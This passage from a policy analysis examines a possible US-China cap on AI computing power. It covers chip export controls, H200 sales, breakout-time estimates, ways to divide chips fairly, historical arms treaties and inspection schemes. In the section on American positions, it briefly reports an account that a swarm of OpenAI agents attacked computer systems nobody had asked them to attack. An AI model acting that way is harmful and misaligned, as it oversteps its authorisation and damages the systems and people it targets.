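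American licences were not the main obstacle. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips of the more than 3.4 million that sellers had asked to export, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the underlying records in November (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent got all 150,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

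Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In January, officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. Engadget reports that officials also worry about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through American territory so that Washington can collect its 25 percent cut.

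McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. That explanation looks weaker now, because Washington offered a much better chip and Beijing still held back most of the supply. It could still be right if Beijing was holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. But Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to late October, enough for about 130,000 chips at $18,000 each, the price implied by the largest alleged smuggling case. Either Nvidia hasn't recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or there are fewer than reported.

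If the figure is right, China could quickly obtain these chips for a breakout, since Beijing could lift its own import restrictions in a day. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would shorten China's breakout time from 662 to about 582 days. This assumes that each country commits 10 percent of its chips, as in the earlier simple case.

### The position in December 2026

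Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with licences, and gave no public reason. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions and that remote access had been "curtailed", WFTV reports. A year earlier, he had suggested that Blackwell chips "could be sold on" once Nvidia was two to four generations ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. Together, his statements describe a rolling delay, in which China can buy chips once American companies prefer newer ones.

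Congress may soon make the controls harder to relax. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The three bills had not yet become law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.
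- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and would then extend American controls to foreign companies. They would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned such servicing outright.

A president who wanted to offer China Blackwell chips in return for a cap might therefore have to persuade Congress first. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

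### Insurance for one side, inferiority for the other

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much of the American advantage in new computing power depends on the controls. It considered the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Trump later declined to sell to China. With a complete ban and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. If China smuggled 4 percent of American chips, the ratio would fall to about 12. If China could buy B30As in the same proportion as it bought Nvidia's products before 2022, the ratio would be about four. The size of the advantage could therefore depend as much on enforcement as on the rules.

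This advantage would give the United States longer to respond if China broke out, but most of the benefit disappears if methods keep improving. An additional 3 million H200s would shorten China's breakout time by 241 days now, but by only nine days, from 198 to 189, after three years of threefold yearly progress.

Beijing can find support for its interpretation in American documents. The January rule, which relaxed the controls, cites the need to maintain the United States' "technological superiority" and aims to keep China's computing capability below America's. Chinese companies can hope to overcome such a policy while the race continues, but they could lose that hope under a cap that kept the policy in place.

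The controls may also shorten China's breakout time in the long run. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have clearly accelerated Beijing's push for self-reliance. But China set that goal in 2014, long before they were imposed, and relaxing the controls now wouldn't make Beijing abandon it.

### What 3 million H200s would do

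McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power in a single year than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Huawei would need more than three years to match those exports at its estimated 2026 rate of 880,000 H100e. Actual deliveries have been far smaller than in this scenario, but the licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, so the number was not absurd.

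The sales would double China's mid-2026 stock to about 6 million H100e and reduce the American advantage from about 7:1 to less than 4:1. China's computing time would fall from 482 days to 241, bringing its total to 421 days. The American total would stay at 246 days if Nvidia made the chips in addition to its other production, but would rise to 256 days if they came out of American supply.

The chips would also ease China's problem with scattered hardware. In McGuire's scenario, four companies each receive 750,000 chips and could each put them all in one data centre. Such a data centre would be nine times the size of Huawei's site at Horinger and about half the size of Colossus 2. It could finish the computing in about 193 days without any national pooling of chips.

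### Four arrangements

The table applies these assumptions to a training-run cap, using mid-2026 stocks. It also shows computing times for an equal cap of 300,000 H100e, where production after the breakout matters most. In the last column, both countries have destroyed their surplus chips and commit all their remaining ones.

| Arrangement | Training-run cap: United States / China (total days) | Equal cap of 300,000 H100e: United States / China (days of computing) |
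|---|---|---|
| Keep all controls | 246 / 662 | 211 / 370 |
| Sell 3 million H200s, keep equipment controls | 246 to 256 / 421 | 211 / 370 |
| Supply 3 million monitored H200s, end Chinese production | 246 to 256 / 421 | 211 / 482 |
| Joint supply rules that cut off any violator | 246 / 662 at the present ratio of chips | 482 / 370 or less |

Keeping all the controls requires the least of Washington. It would only have to trust Beijing to observe the cap, and it could still relax the controls later because BIS can change its rules without advance notice. Beijing would have to trust Washington not to tighten the controls further after China accepted a limit. Under a proportional freeze, China's stock would shrink to about 2.7 million H100e after three years if Huawei could not replace all the chips that wore out, and China's breakout time would rise to about 716 days.

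Arms agreements coexisted with technology controls during the Cold War. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, which was still operating when the arms treaties of 1972, 1987 and 1991 were signed. In 1987 a scandal broke over Japanese and Norwegian companies that had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, but Washington and Moscow still signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that December. The Soviet Union could build its missiles without Western suppliers, however, so CoCom didn't stop it from building as many as the treaties allowed, whereas chip controls could keep China from reaching its limit under a cap.

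Relaxing export controls on chips while keeping them on chipmaking equipment would give China a visible reward and limit its ability to make its own replacements. The United States could halt deliveries overnight, but it couldn't recall chips that had already arrived and would have to trust China not to pool them. China would be relying on a supply that has stopped and restarted several times since 2025.

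Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales would also weaken Huawei by taking its customers. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei is limited by how many chips it can produce, and that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips by restricting imports. Events in 2026 support this reply, so imported chips would probably supplement Chinese production without displacing much of it.

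A better version under a proportional freeze would be to sell China only replacement chips and require it to destroy old chips with the same rated computing power. That would keep China's stock at 3 million H100e instead of 2.7 million and shorten its breakout time by about 54 days after three years, compared with 241 days if it received 3 million additional chips. Breakout time would shorten somewhat more if China destroyed Ascends, because Nvidia chips appear to reach about twice as high a share of their rated speed in training.

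The United States would go further if it supplied monitored chips in exchange for limits on Chinese production. To replace Huawei's estimated 2026 output, it would have to supply about 880,000 H200s a year, almost exactly the number of chips BIS had approved by May. China's stock would grow as before, but the American supply would stop if China broke out. If China had closed its accelerator and HBM production lines, its computing time from a 300,000-chip cap would rise from 370 days to 482.

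The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and may receive peaceful nuclear technology. Suppliers usually sell reactors and fuel but guard the technology for enriching uranium, much as the United States might sell chips but not the machines to make them. The bargain can fail, as it did when India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

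Chips are harder to supply safely than reactor fuel. Ordinary fuel needs more enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb, and a reactor consumes it. China could use an H200 in a forbidden training run the day it decided to break the cap, and the chip would keep working for years. Location tracking would show that China had moved its chips but wouldn't stop it from using them. If Washington could also switch them off remotely, China's breakout time under a training-run cap would return to 662 days. Beijing already suspects that the H200 has hidden vulnerabilities, so it would be unlikely to accept a declared off switch.

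China would also be shutting factories that would need at least five months to restart, while Washington could end deliveries immediately. Beijing would have to trust several future presidents and Congresses to keep supplying it, and Washington would have to trust that China had no hidden memory plants.

Joint supply rules would replace American controls with limits that apply equally to both countries. The two governments would agree on annual volumes with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the suppliers would cut off whichever country broke out. This would answer Beijing's complaint about one-sided controls, but a cut-off would hurt the United States much more because it depends on foreign factories. From a 300,000-chip cap, the United States would need almost four months longer than China. If the rules also let China buy enough equipment to make 12 million H100e a year,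 the low end of Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China would need only about 219 days of computing.

Washington would therefore probably accept joint rules only if they also limited Chinese factories or let the United States keep a stockpile. Beijing would have to believe that Taiwan and American allies would refuse to supply the United States. It has good reason to doubt this, since TSMC depends on American equipment.

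Abolishing national controls would also be hard to reverse. BIS could restore its own rules quickly, but it would have to persuade the allies again, and machines already delivered to China could make chips for many years. When Western governments dissolved CoCom in 1994, they replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which each member decides for itself what to export. They never restored the veto that CoCom had given each member over the others' sales.

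## Willingness to agree and the question of fairness

A shared compute cap could make both countries safer and still fail, because it would also change their relative strength. The United States has about seven times as many AI chips as China, so every obvious way of dividing the permitted chips gives one side a serious complaint. Equal ceilings would require the United States to give up most of its chips and might not require China to give up any, while equal percentage cuts would preserve the American lead. The two governments have not yet begun to argue about this. The AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 concerns risks and incidents, not a compute cap.

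### Why a deal that helps both can fail

Rival governments care about relative gains, or how much a deal gives them compared with the other side. In the simple case worked out earlier, the United States could break out in 246 days and China in 662, an American lead of 416 days. An equal stock cap of 1 million H100e would put both at 325 days. If the cap also prevented a dangerous accident, both countries would benefit, but the United States would have given up its whole lead, while China would have caught up. An American government that worried mainly about accidents should sign, but one that worried mainly about its margin over China might refuse even if it believed every warning about accidents.

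A deal can also fail because today's balance may not last. A country that expects to grow weaker has a reason to use its strength now, and its rising rival can't credibly promise restraint once it is stronger. The type of cap determines which country has this worry. Under a low equal stock cap that doesn't cover memory plants, Washington would fear that by 2030 China will have built the industry it lacks today. Under a training-run cap, the American chip stock could reach 20 to 30 times China's by the end of 2029, so Beijing would have the stronger reason to break out early.

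The stronger side could try to pay the weaker one to agree, but its promise to keep paying is hard to believe. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between a leader and a laggard. Both do research in rounds, discoveries come at random, and some of them harm both countries. The first country to reach a transformative AI system gains a large advantage over the other. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

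Sharing technology works better in the model. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research in return. Because the laggard keeps up, it could always resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal. The deal can hold even if the two sides can't monitor each other perfectly.

Whether the two sides can avoid a race also depends on the size of the gap between them. If ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race when the laggard is far enough behind. If ordinary advances are worth more and the prize for finishing first is large, they avoid a race only when the laggard is close enough to force a deal. The second case looks more like the present, since AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Goldstein and Salib (2025) likewise argue in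 *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that recent Chinese advances make collaboration the rational American response.

The model implies that China's ability to resume racing is what would hold Washington to its promises, but Washington wants a compute cap in order to weaken that ability. A cap that left China needing several years to break out would reassure Americans but give Beijing little protection if a later US president tightened the terms. The model doesn't match a shared cap exactly, because only the laggard gives up research in the model, whereas a shared cap would restrain both countries.

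### American positions in 2026

Some Americans want to slow down while staying ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety.

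Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He isn't proposing to halt training.

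He also wants to make sure a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Of the three cap designs, a proportional freeze that keeps export controls would fit these aims best. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy would also be good for its business.

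President Trump rejected a slowdown at the end of a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September, telling reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and said he would rather not open up American technology to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said the same month that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

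Trump's estimate of the lead is well above the six to nine months that most of the evidence on models supports. The difference matters for bargaining because a government that thinks it is 18 months ahead and extending its lead sees little reason to freeze the race, but might be glad to if it thought its lead was shrinking.

### Chinese positions

Chinese commentators assume that the second motive is the real one. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He doubted that any American company would itself slow down. Other experts quoted in the article said that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to contain China.

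The state-owned China Daily called Amodei's proposal "self-serving" in an editorial on 14 September. It described support for the proposal from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as a coordinated play to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticized fearmongering and "vicious competition". State media choose their experts, so these articles are better evidence of the official line than of expert opinion. The official line is accurate on one point, since Amodei did say that he wanted to keep the American lead. He could be sincere about both that aim and the danger.

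Beijing shares some of Amodei's concern. On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body working under the Cyberspace Administration released an updated AI safety framework. It finds that AI is tending towards "recursive self-improvement", the process he fears, and calls for vigilance in case the technology develops faster than people can control it. Even the editorial called for cooperation on problems that neither country could manage alone. But neither document proposes a limit on computing power. A country that is behind might welcome a pause that gave it time to catch up, or one that reduced a danger it took seriously, without being willing to accept a smaller allowance of chips forever.

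Amodei's wording may have made agreement harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objected that China was unlikely to negotiate after being labelled authoritarian and a grave danger. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he suggested that the two countries start from what both stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on strategic arms. That might make negotiations easier, but the two countries would still have to agree on how to divide the chips.

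### What the summits produced

The September summit led to agreements between the United States and China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents. VOA noted that he did not say whether the alert channel was working yet. He did not mention a limit on chips or training runs.

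Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

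Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology might be "too super". This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. They might eventually include a limit on compute, but he said nothing to suggest one. He also said he would be content for China to get only older American chips, or none.

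Some analysts think the talks themselves benefit Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese professor quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said Xi's goal was to drag things out and keep talking. That would make sense if Beijing expects to bargain from a stronger position once it can make its own high-bandwidth memory, but less so if the American stock of chips keeps growing faster than China's in the meantime.

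### The argument that any cap would favor China

In July 2026, the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, published the bluntest American case against a deal, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants limits on AI partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party can let Chinese ones ignore it. They also argue that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

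They recommend that the United States go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software, cloud services and talent. By the estimates they cite, the bottlenecks in the supply chain that make this possible will last for five to ten years. (Their own note discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing that figure.)

An agreement to slow down with a low equal ceiling would erase the American lead in chips on the first day, but a proportional freeze would not, because it would hold China to its present stock as well. Even if the United States slowed down alone, it would probably lose only part of its lead, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. American companies would lose revenue, but it wouldn't necessarily go to their Chinese competitors.

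Cheating is the more serious objection, and the answer depends on what inspectors could find. Dodge and Hochberg think that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, models and talent. Yet their policy requires the government to know where chips go and who uses them, and they complain that it doesn't know this now. If Washington could enforce export controls well enough to deprive China of compute, it would already have much of the information it needed to check a cap. In their historical example, the Treaty of Versailles, other governments knew that Germany was violating the terms and did nothing, so better inspection alone would not have saved the treaty.

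Dodge and Hochberg also predict that China will join an agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. If both governments bargained that way, they could not agree on a cap, since an advantage for one is a disadvantage for the other. They can reach a deal only if each places some value on its own safety, whatever the other gains.

### Five ways to divide the chips

The table applies five standards of fairness to the stocks at the end of 2025, 14.4 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China. Under every standard except percentage cuts, China keeps its stock and the standard determines the American ceiling. Figures are in millions of H100e.

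| Standard | United States keeps | China keeps | United States gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 0 |
| Equal cuts of 50 percent | 7.2 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Equal breakout times, same committed share | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 0 |
| Equal breakout times, China commits 50 percent and the United States 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| By population | 0.5 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 0 |
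| By size of economy | 3.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0 |

Equal ceilings are the easiest to explain and to write into a treaty. They also treat the two countries as equals, which matters a great deal to Beijing. At a ceiling of 2 million H100e, the United States would give up 86 percent of its chips. A lower ceiling would spread the loss more evenly, but the United States would still lose a larger share. At 300,000, it would give up 98 percent of its chips and China 85 percent.

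Equal percentage cuts widen the gap in breakout times and leave China further behind, even though they look neutral because both countries give up the same share of their chips. Halving both stocks doubles both computing times. In the earlier example, China's would rise from about 24 months to 48 and the American one from a little over three months to less than seven, so the gap would grow from about 20 months to 41.

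Equal breakout times most closely reflect what each government fears, but the two sides would have to agree on how each would behave in a breakout. If each could commit the same share of its chips, the standard gives the same result as equal ceilings. If China could commit five times as large a share, the United States could keep five times as many chips, and both would need 325 days. Washington would therefore emphasize Beijing's power over Chinese companies, and Beijing would emphasize the poor performance of Ascend chips, which appear to achieve half the utilization of Nvidia's. If China had only Ascends and both countries committed the same share, the American ceiling would fall to 1 million chips. Reasonable assumptions put that ceiling anywhere from 1 million to 10 million, so either side could easily argue in bad faith for the assumptions that favor it.

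Better training methods would slowly settle that argument for any fixed level of capability, because they would narrow the gap between the two countries' breakout times. Under a proportional freeze, the two times would be within weeks of each other after three years, without either country giving up any chips.

Dividing compute by population assumes that everyone has an equal claim to the benefits of AI. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 42 H100e for every thousand people and China had 1.4. If the two countries divided their present total of 16.4 million H100e by population, China would be allowed 13.2 million and the United States 3.2 million. No American government would agree to that, and China couldn't fill its allowance for years without foreign chips.

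Each country can measure need to its own advantage, although need sounds like a more practical basis for the ceilings. The American economy is roughly one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, which gives the figure in the table. Adjusted for prices in each country, China's economy is larger, which would put the American ceiling below 2 million. Measuring need by current use would favor the United States, because its companies serve customers around the world. China's need is also hard to estimate. The earlier estimate of Chinese demand by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino is about 560,000 H100e if every chip is busy and 2.8 million if only a fifth are.

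### Battleships and missiles

Governments have accepted unequal limits before. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships to 525,000 tons each for the first two and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, based the ratio on the ships each navy already had or was building, so the treaty resembled a proportional freeze combined with cuts. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which the Japanese government told its delegates they could go that low.

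Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a lower naval ratio because his country could not win a building race against the American economy. A weaker country may agree to inferiority if it expects to do worse in an unlimited race, and Beijing might make the same calculation about chips. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer near home than the ratio suggests.

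The treaty is also a precedent for a leading country accepting limits. The United States was building enough battleships to overtake the British navy, but it scrapped most of them and accepted parity. This was easier because many of the ships were unfinished and Congress wanted to save money. The United States might similarly find it easier to give up planned data centres than working ones.

Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower number. In 1934 Japan demanded an equal ceiling, or "common upper limit." The United States and Britain refused, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The ratio had given the treaty's opponents a grievance that was easy to understand, though Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and the military's growing power at home also contributed to the withdrawal.

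The missile agreement of 1972 set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. It froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and it allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines. President Nixon could accept this because American missiles carried more warheads and the agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead. The agreement was also due to last only five years.

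Even so, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand that no later treaty leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed on 2,400 missiles and bombers each, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the ceilings equal. Americans had insisted on equal numbers even though, by several measures, they were not behind. Chinese leaders could expect similar criticism at home if they signed an unequal cap, whatever they got in exchange.

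Neither precedent involved an inequality near seven to one. The naval ratio was about 1.7 to one, and the missile limits allowed the Soviet Union about 1.5 times as many launchers as the United States. Extra missiles also lose their value once each side can destroy the other, as Stafford and Trager point out, while further advances in AI remain useful. China would therefore have more reason to resent a smaller allowance of chips than the United States had to resent fewer launchers.

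One way to soften an unequal cap is to restrict how the stronger side can use its advantage, as the 1922 ban on fortifications did. Suppose a proportional freeze also limited every site to 100,000 H100e. Huawei's data centre at Horinger would comply, but Colossus 2 would have to be divided among about 15 sites. The United States could keep its chips for serving customers but would find it harder to combine them for one training run. The limit would offer less protection if developers learned to train efficiently across many sites.

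The unequal ratio could also have an end date. If the United States reduced its stock of chips by 18 percent a year and China stayed at 2 million, the two stocks would be equal after ten years. Because chips last about five years, Washington could make most of the reductions by not replacing old ones. But Beijing would have to believe that American presidents would continue the reductions in year eight, when most of the lead had gone, even though each president would be tempted to stop.

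### Paying for consent

Under equal ceilings, the United States would need compensation. At $18,000 per H100e, the price implied by the largest alleged smuggling case, the 12.4 million surplus chips would be worth about $220 billion. Legal buyers probably paid less, but owners would also lose the income the chips earn. China could offer secure supplies of rare earths or better access to its markets, though it could withdraw either after the chips were gone.

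Under a proportional freeze or equal percentage cuts, China is the country to compensate. The United States could share computing power without sharing control of it. Suppose both countries halved their stocks, leaving China with 1 million H100e, and the United States lent Chinese hospitals, universities and companies remote use of another 1 million. China would have as much compute for civilian purposes as before. Its breakout capacity would be only the 1 million at home, because the United States could cut off the rest in minutes. China would still keep anything it had already learned from using the borrowed chips. Chinese hospitals would depend on American goodwill, so Beijing might insist that a neutral country run the data centres.

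Sharing technology would make China less dependent. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or release particular advances on a schedule. The laggard would also benefit from the leader's testing and wouldn't have to repeat its mistakes. The model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think the treaty's help with civilian nuclear power was one reason Egypt and Ukraine chose not to have them.

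Dangerous capabilities are harder to withhold when sharing AI than when sharing nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg observe that a single model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein. They also note that technology and trained people from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme occasionally ended up in weapons projects. Giving China an American model would shorten a Chinese breakout, perhaps considerably, since learning from American developers appears to be worth about as much as a fourfold increase in chips. Sharing new medicines and safety research would be much less risky, but it would do less to keep China within reach of the leader, and in Stafford and Trager's model that closeness sustains the bargain.

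American policy in late 2026 leaves little room for any of these offers. Trump has said that a leader doesn't open up its technology, the November rule restricts the remote access that a lending scheme would use, and the dialogue with China covers only the exchange of testing methods and incident warnings.

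## What each side would need to verify

China would mainly need to know what the largest American data centres were computing, because it would have only months to notice an American breakout. The United States would have longer to notice a Chinese one, but a few hundred thousand uncounted chips could shorten that time by more than a year, so it would mainly need to know how many chips China had. The checks needed to establish this would also show inspectors things that both governments want to hide.

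### What each country would fear

Colossus 2, the largest American site, could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 98 days. Under a training-run cap, it would stay open to run existing models for customers, and its owner could return it to training without building anything. Beijing would also worry about private companies that Washington doesn't fully control, and about the roughly 3 million H100e that American companies own abroad.

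No single known Chinese site is as threatening, since Horinger would need almost five years for the same run. Washington would worry more about chips China had not declared, factories that could make more, and a state project that brought them together.

| Fear | Evidence needed | Possible check | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: large American clusters resume training | What the chips are computing | Continuous on-site monitoring; slower links between chips | Whether monitors can always tell training from permitted work |
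| China: a private company trains a forbidden model | Each developer's runs and cloud use | Declared workloads, some of which inspectors rerun | How much companies may keep secret |
| China: American chips in third countries | Location and operator of each large site | A shared register; inspections with the host's consent | Whether every host cooperates |
| United States: uncounted Chinese chips | A total that matches sales and customs records | Inventory audits; satellite images; challenge inspections | Small sites and chips without records |
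| United States: Chinese production | Output of chip, memory and packaging plants | Counts at factory gates; audits of stored parts | Undeclared plants and stockpiles |
| United States: a state-directed project | Signs that officials are gathering chips and staff | Notice of chip transfers; interviews; whistleblowers | Work inside military sites |

Whistleblowers would probably help China detect American violations more than they would help the United States detect Chinese ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would void non-disclosure contracts that stop people from reporting violations, and require governments to offer informants asylum and safe travel. China restricts foreign travel by some of its AI staff, so a Chinese engineer would find it harder to use these protections than an American would.

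### Detection plus response

Monitoring is adequate only if detecting a breakout and responding to it together take less time than the breakout itself. The example below uses the breakout times given earlier, 280 days for the United States and 900 for China, and assumes that a response takes 120 days, including the time to confirm the evidence, decide what to do and put the decision into effect.

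| | American breakout | Chinese breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 280 days | 900 days |
| Latest useful detection | Day 160 | Day 780 |
| Time left if an inspection on day 180 finds it | 100 days | 720 days |
| Chance of timely detection with monthly checks | 41% | 94% |

The third row shows the worst case when inspectors visit every 180 days. China would find out 20 days too late, while the United States would have 600 days to spare. The last row assumes that inspectors check every 30 days and that each check has a 10 percent chance of detecting a secret project. China gets five checks before its deadline and the United States gets 26. To give China the same 94 percent chance of detecting a secret project as the United States, inspectors would have to check American sites about every six days.

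The United States could respond to a Chinese breakout with its own and still finish first if it started by day 620. China couldn't do the same, because its own project would take 900 days. It would instead have to stop the American project, for example through economic pressure, which may take more than 120 days.

China's deadline could be even earlier. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. Suppose half of the 180 days of other work comes before the run and half after it. The American run would then last from day 90 to day 190. To stop the run before it finished, China would have to detect the project by day 70, 20 days before the run began. Monitors would therefore have to watch for preparations, such as companies clearing customers off a large cluster, as well as for training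 itself.

### What a hidden stock would change

In the example, each country commits 10 percent of its end-2025 chips, or 1.44 million H100e for the United States and 200,000 for China. If each also had 300,000 undeclared H100e and used them all, China's computing time would fall from about 720 days to 290 and its breakout time from 900 to 470. The American breakout time would fall only from 280 to 263. The United States would have to detect a Chinese project by day 350 instead of day 780, and China would have to detect an American one by day 143 instead of day 160.

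An error of 300,000 H100e is quite plausible, since estimates for smuggled chips alone span more than a million H100e. If both countries' stocks were capped at 300,000 H100e, the difference between them would disappear, because a hidden stock of that size would double either country's computing power.

A project that used only hidden chips would also escape every check at declared sites. With 300,000 H100e, it would take about 662 days in either country. The United States would have less reason to try this, because its declared chips could finish the project in less than half the time.

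Finding hidden chips is probably the weakest part of any agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on controlling chips already under monitoring than on finding hidden ones. It reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but had located the facilities housing only 15 percent of them. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a government with intelligence agencies and legal powers should do better.

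Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A single site with 300,000 H100e would need at least 240 megawatts even with efficient American chips, so it should be easy to find. But if training methods improved threefold a year, 11,000 H100e could do the same job after three years, and inspectors would be looking for a site near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. If the agreement also tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to find the hidden stock only once.

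### Why inspections can be dangerous

More inspection can help deter cheating, but it can also reveal so much that the monitoring country gains a military advantage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one country can secretly arm and the other can watch it. Leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of future benefits, the first country has no reason to cheat if

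[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the two countries' combined loss if the deal collapsed. G is what the cheater would gain by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. The required τ rises with λ, so a country that can arm faster needs closer monitoring.

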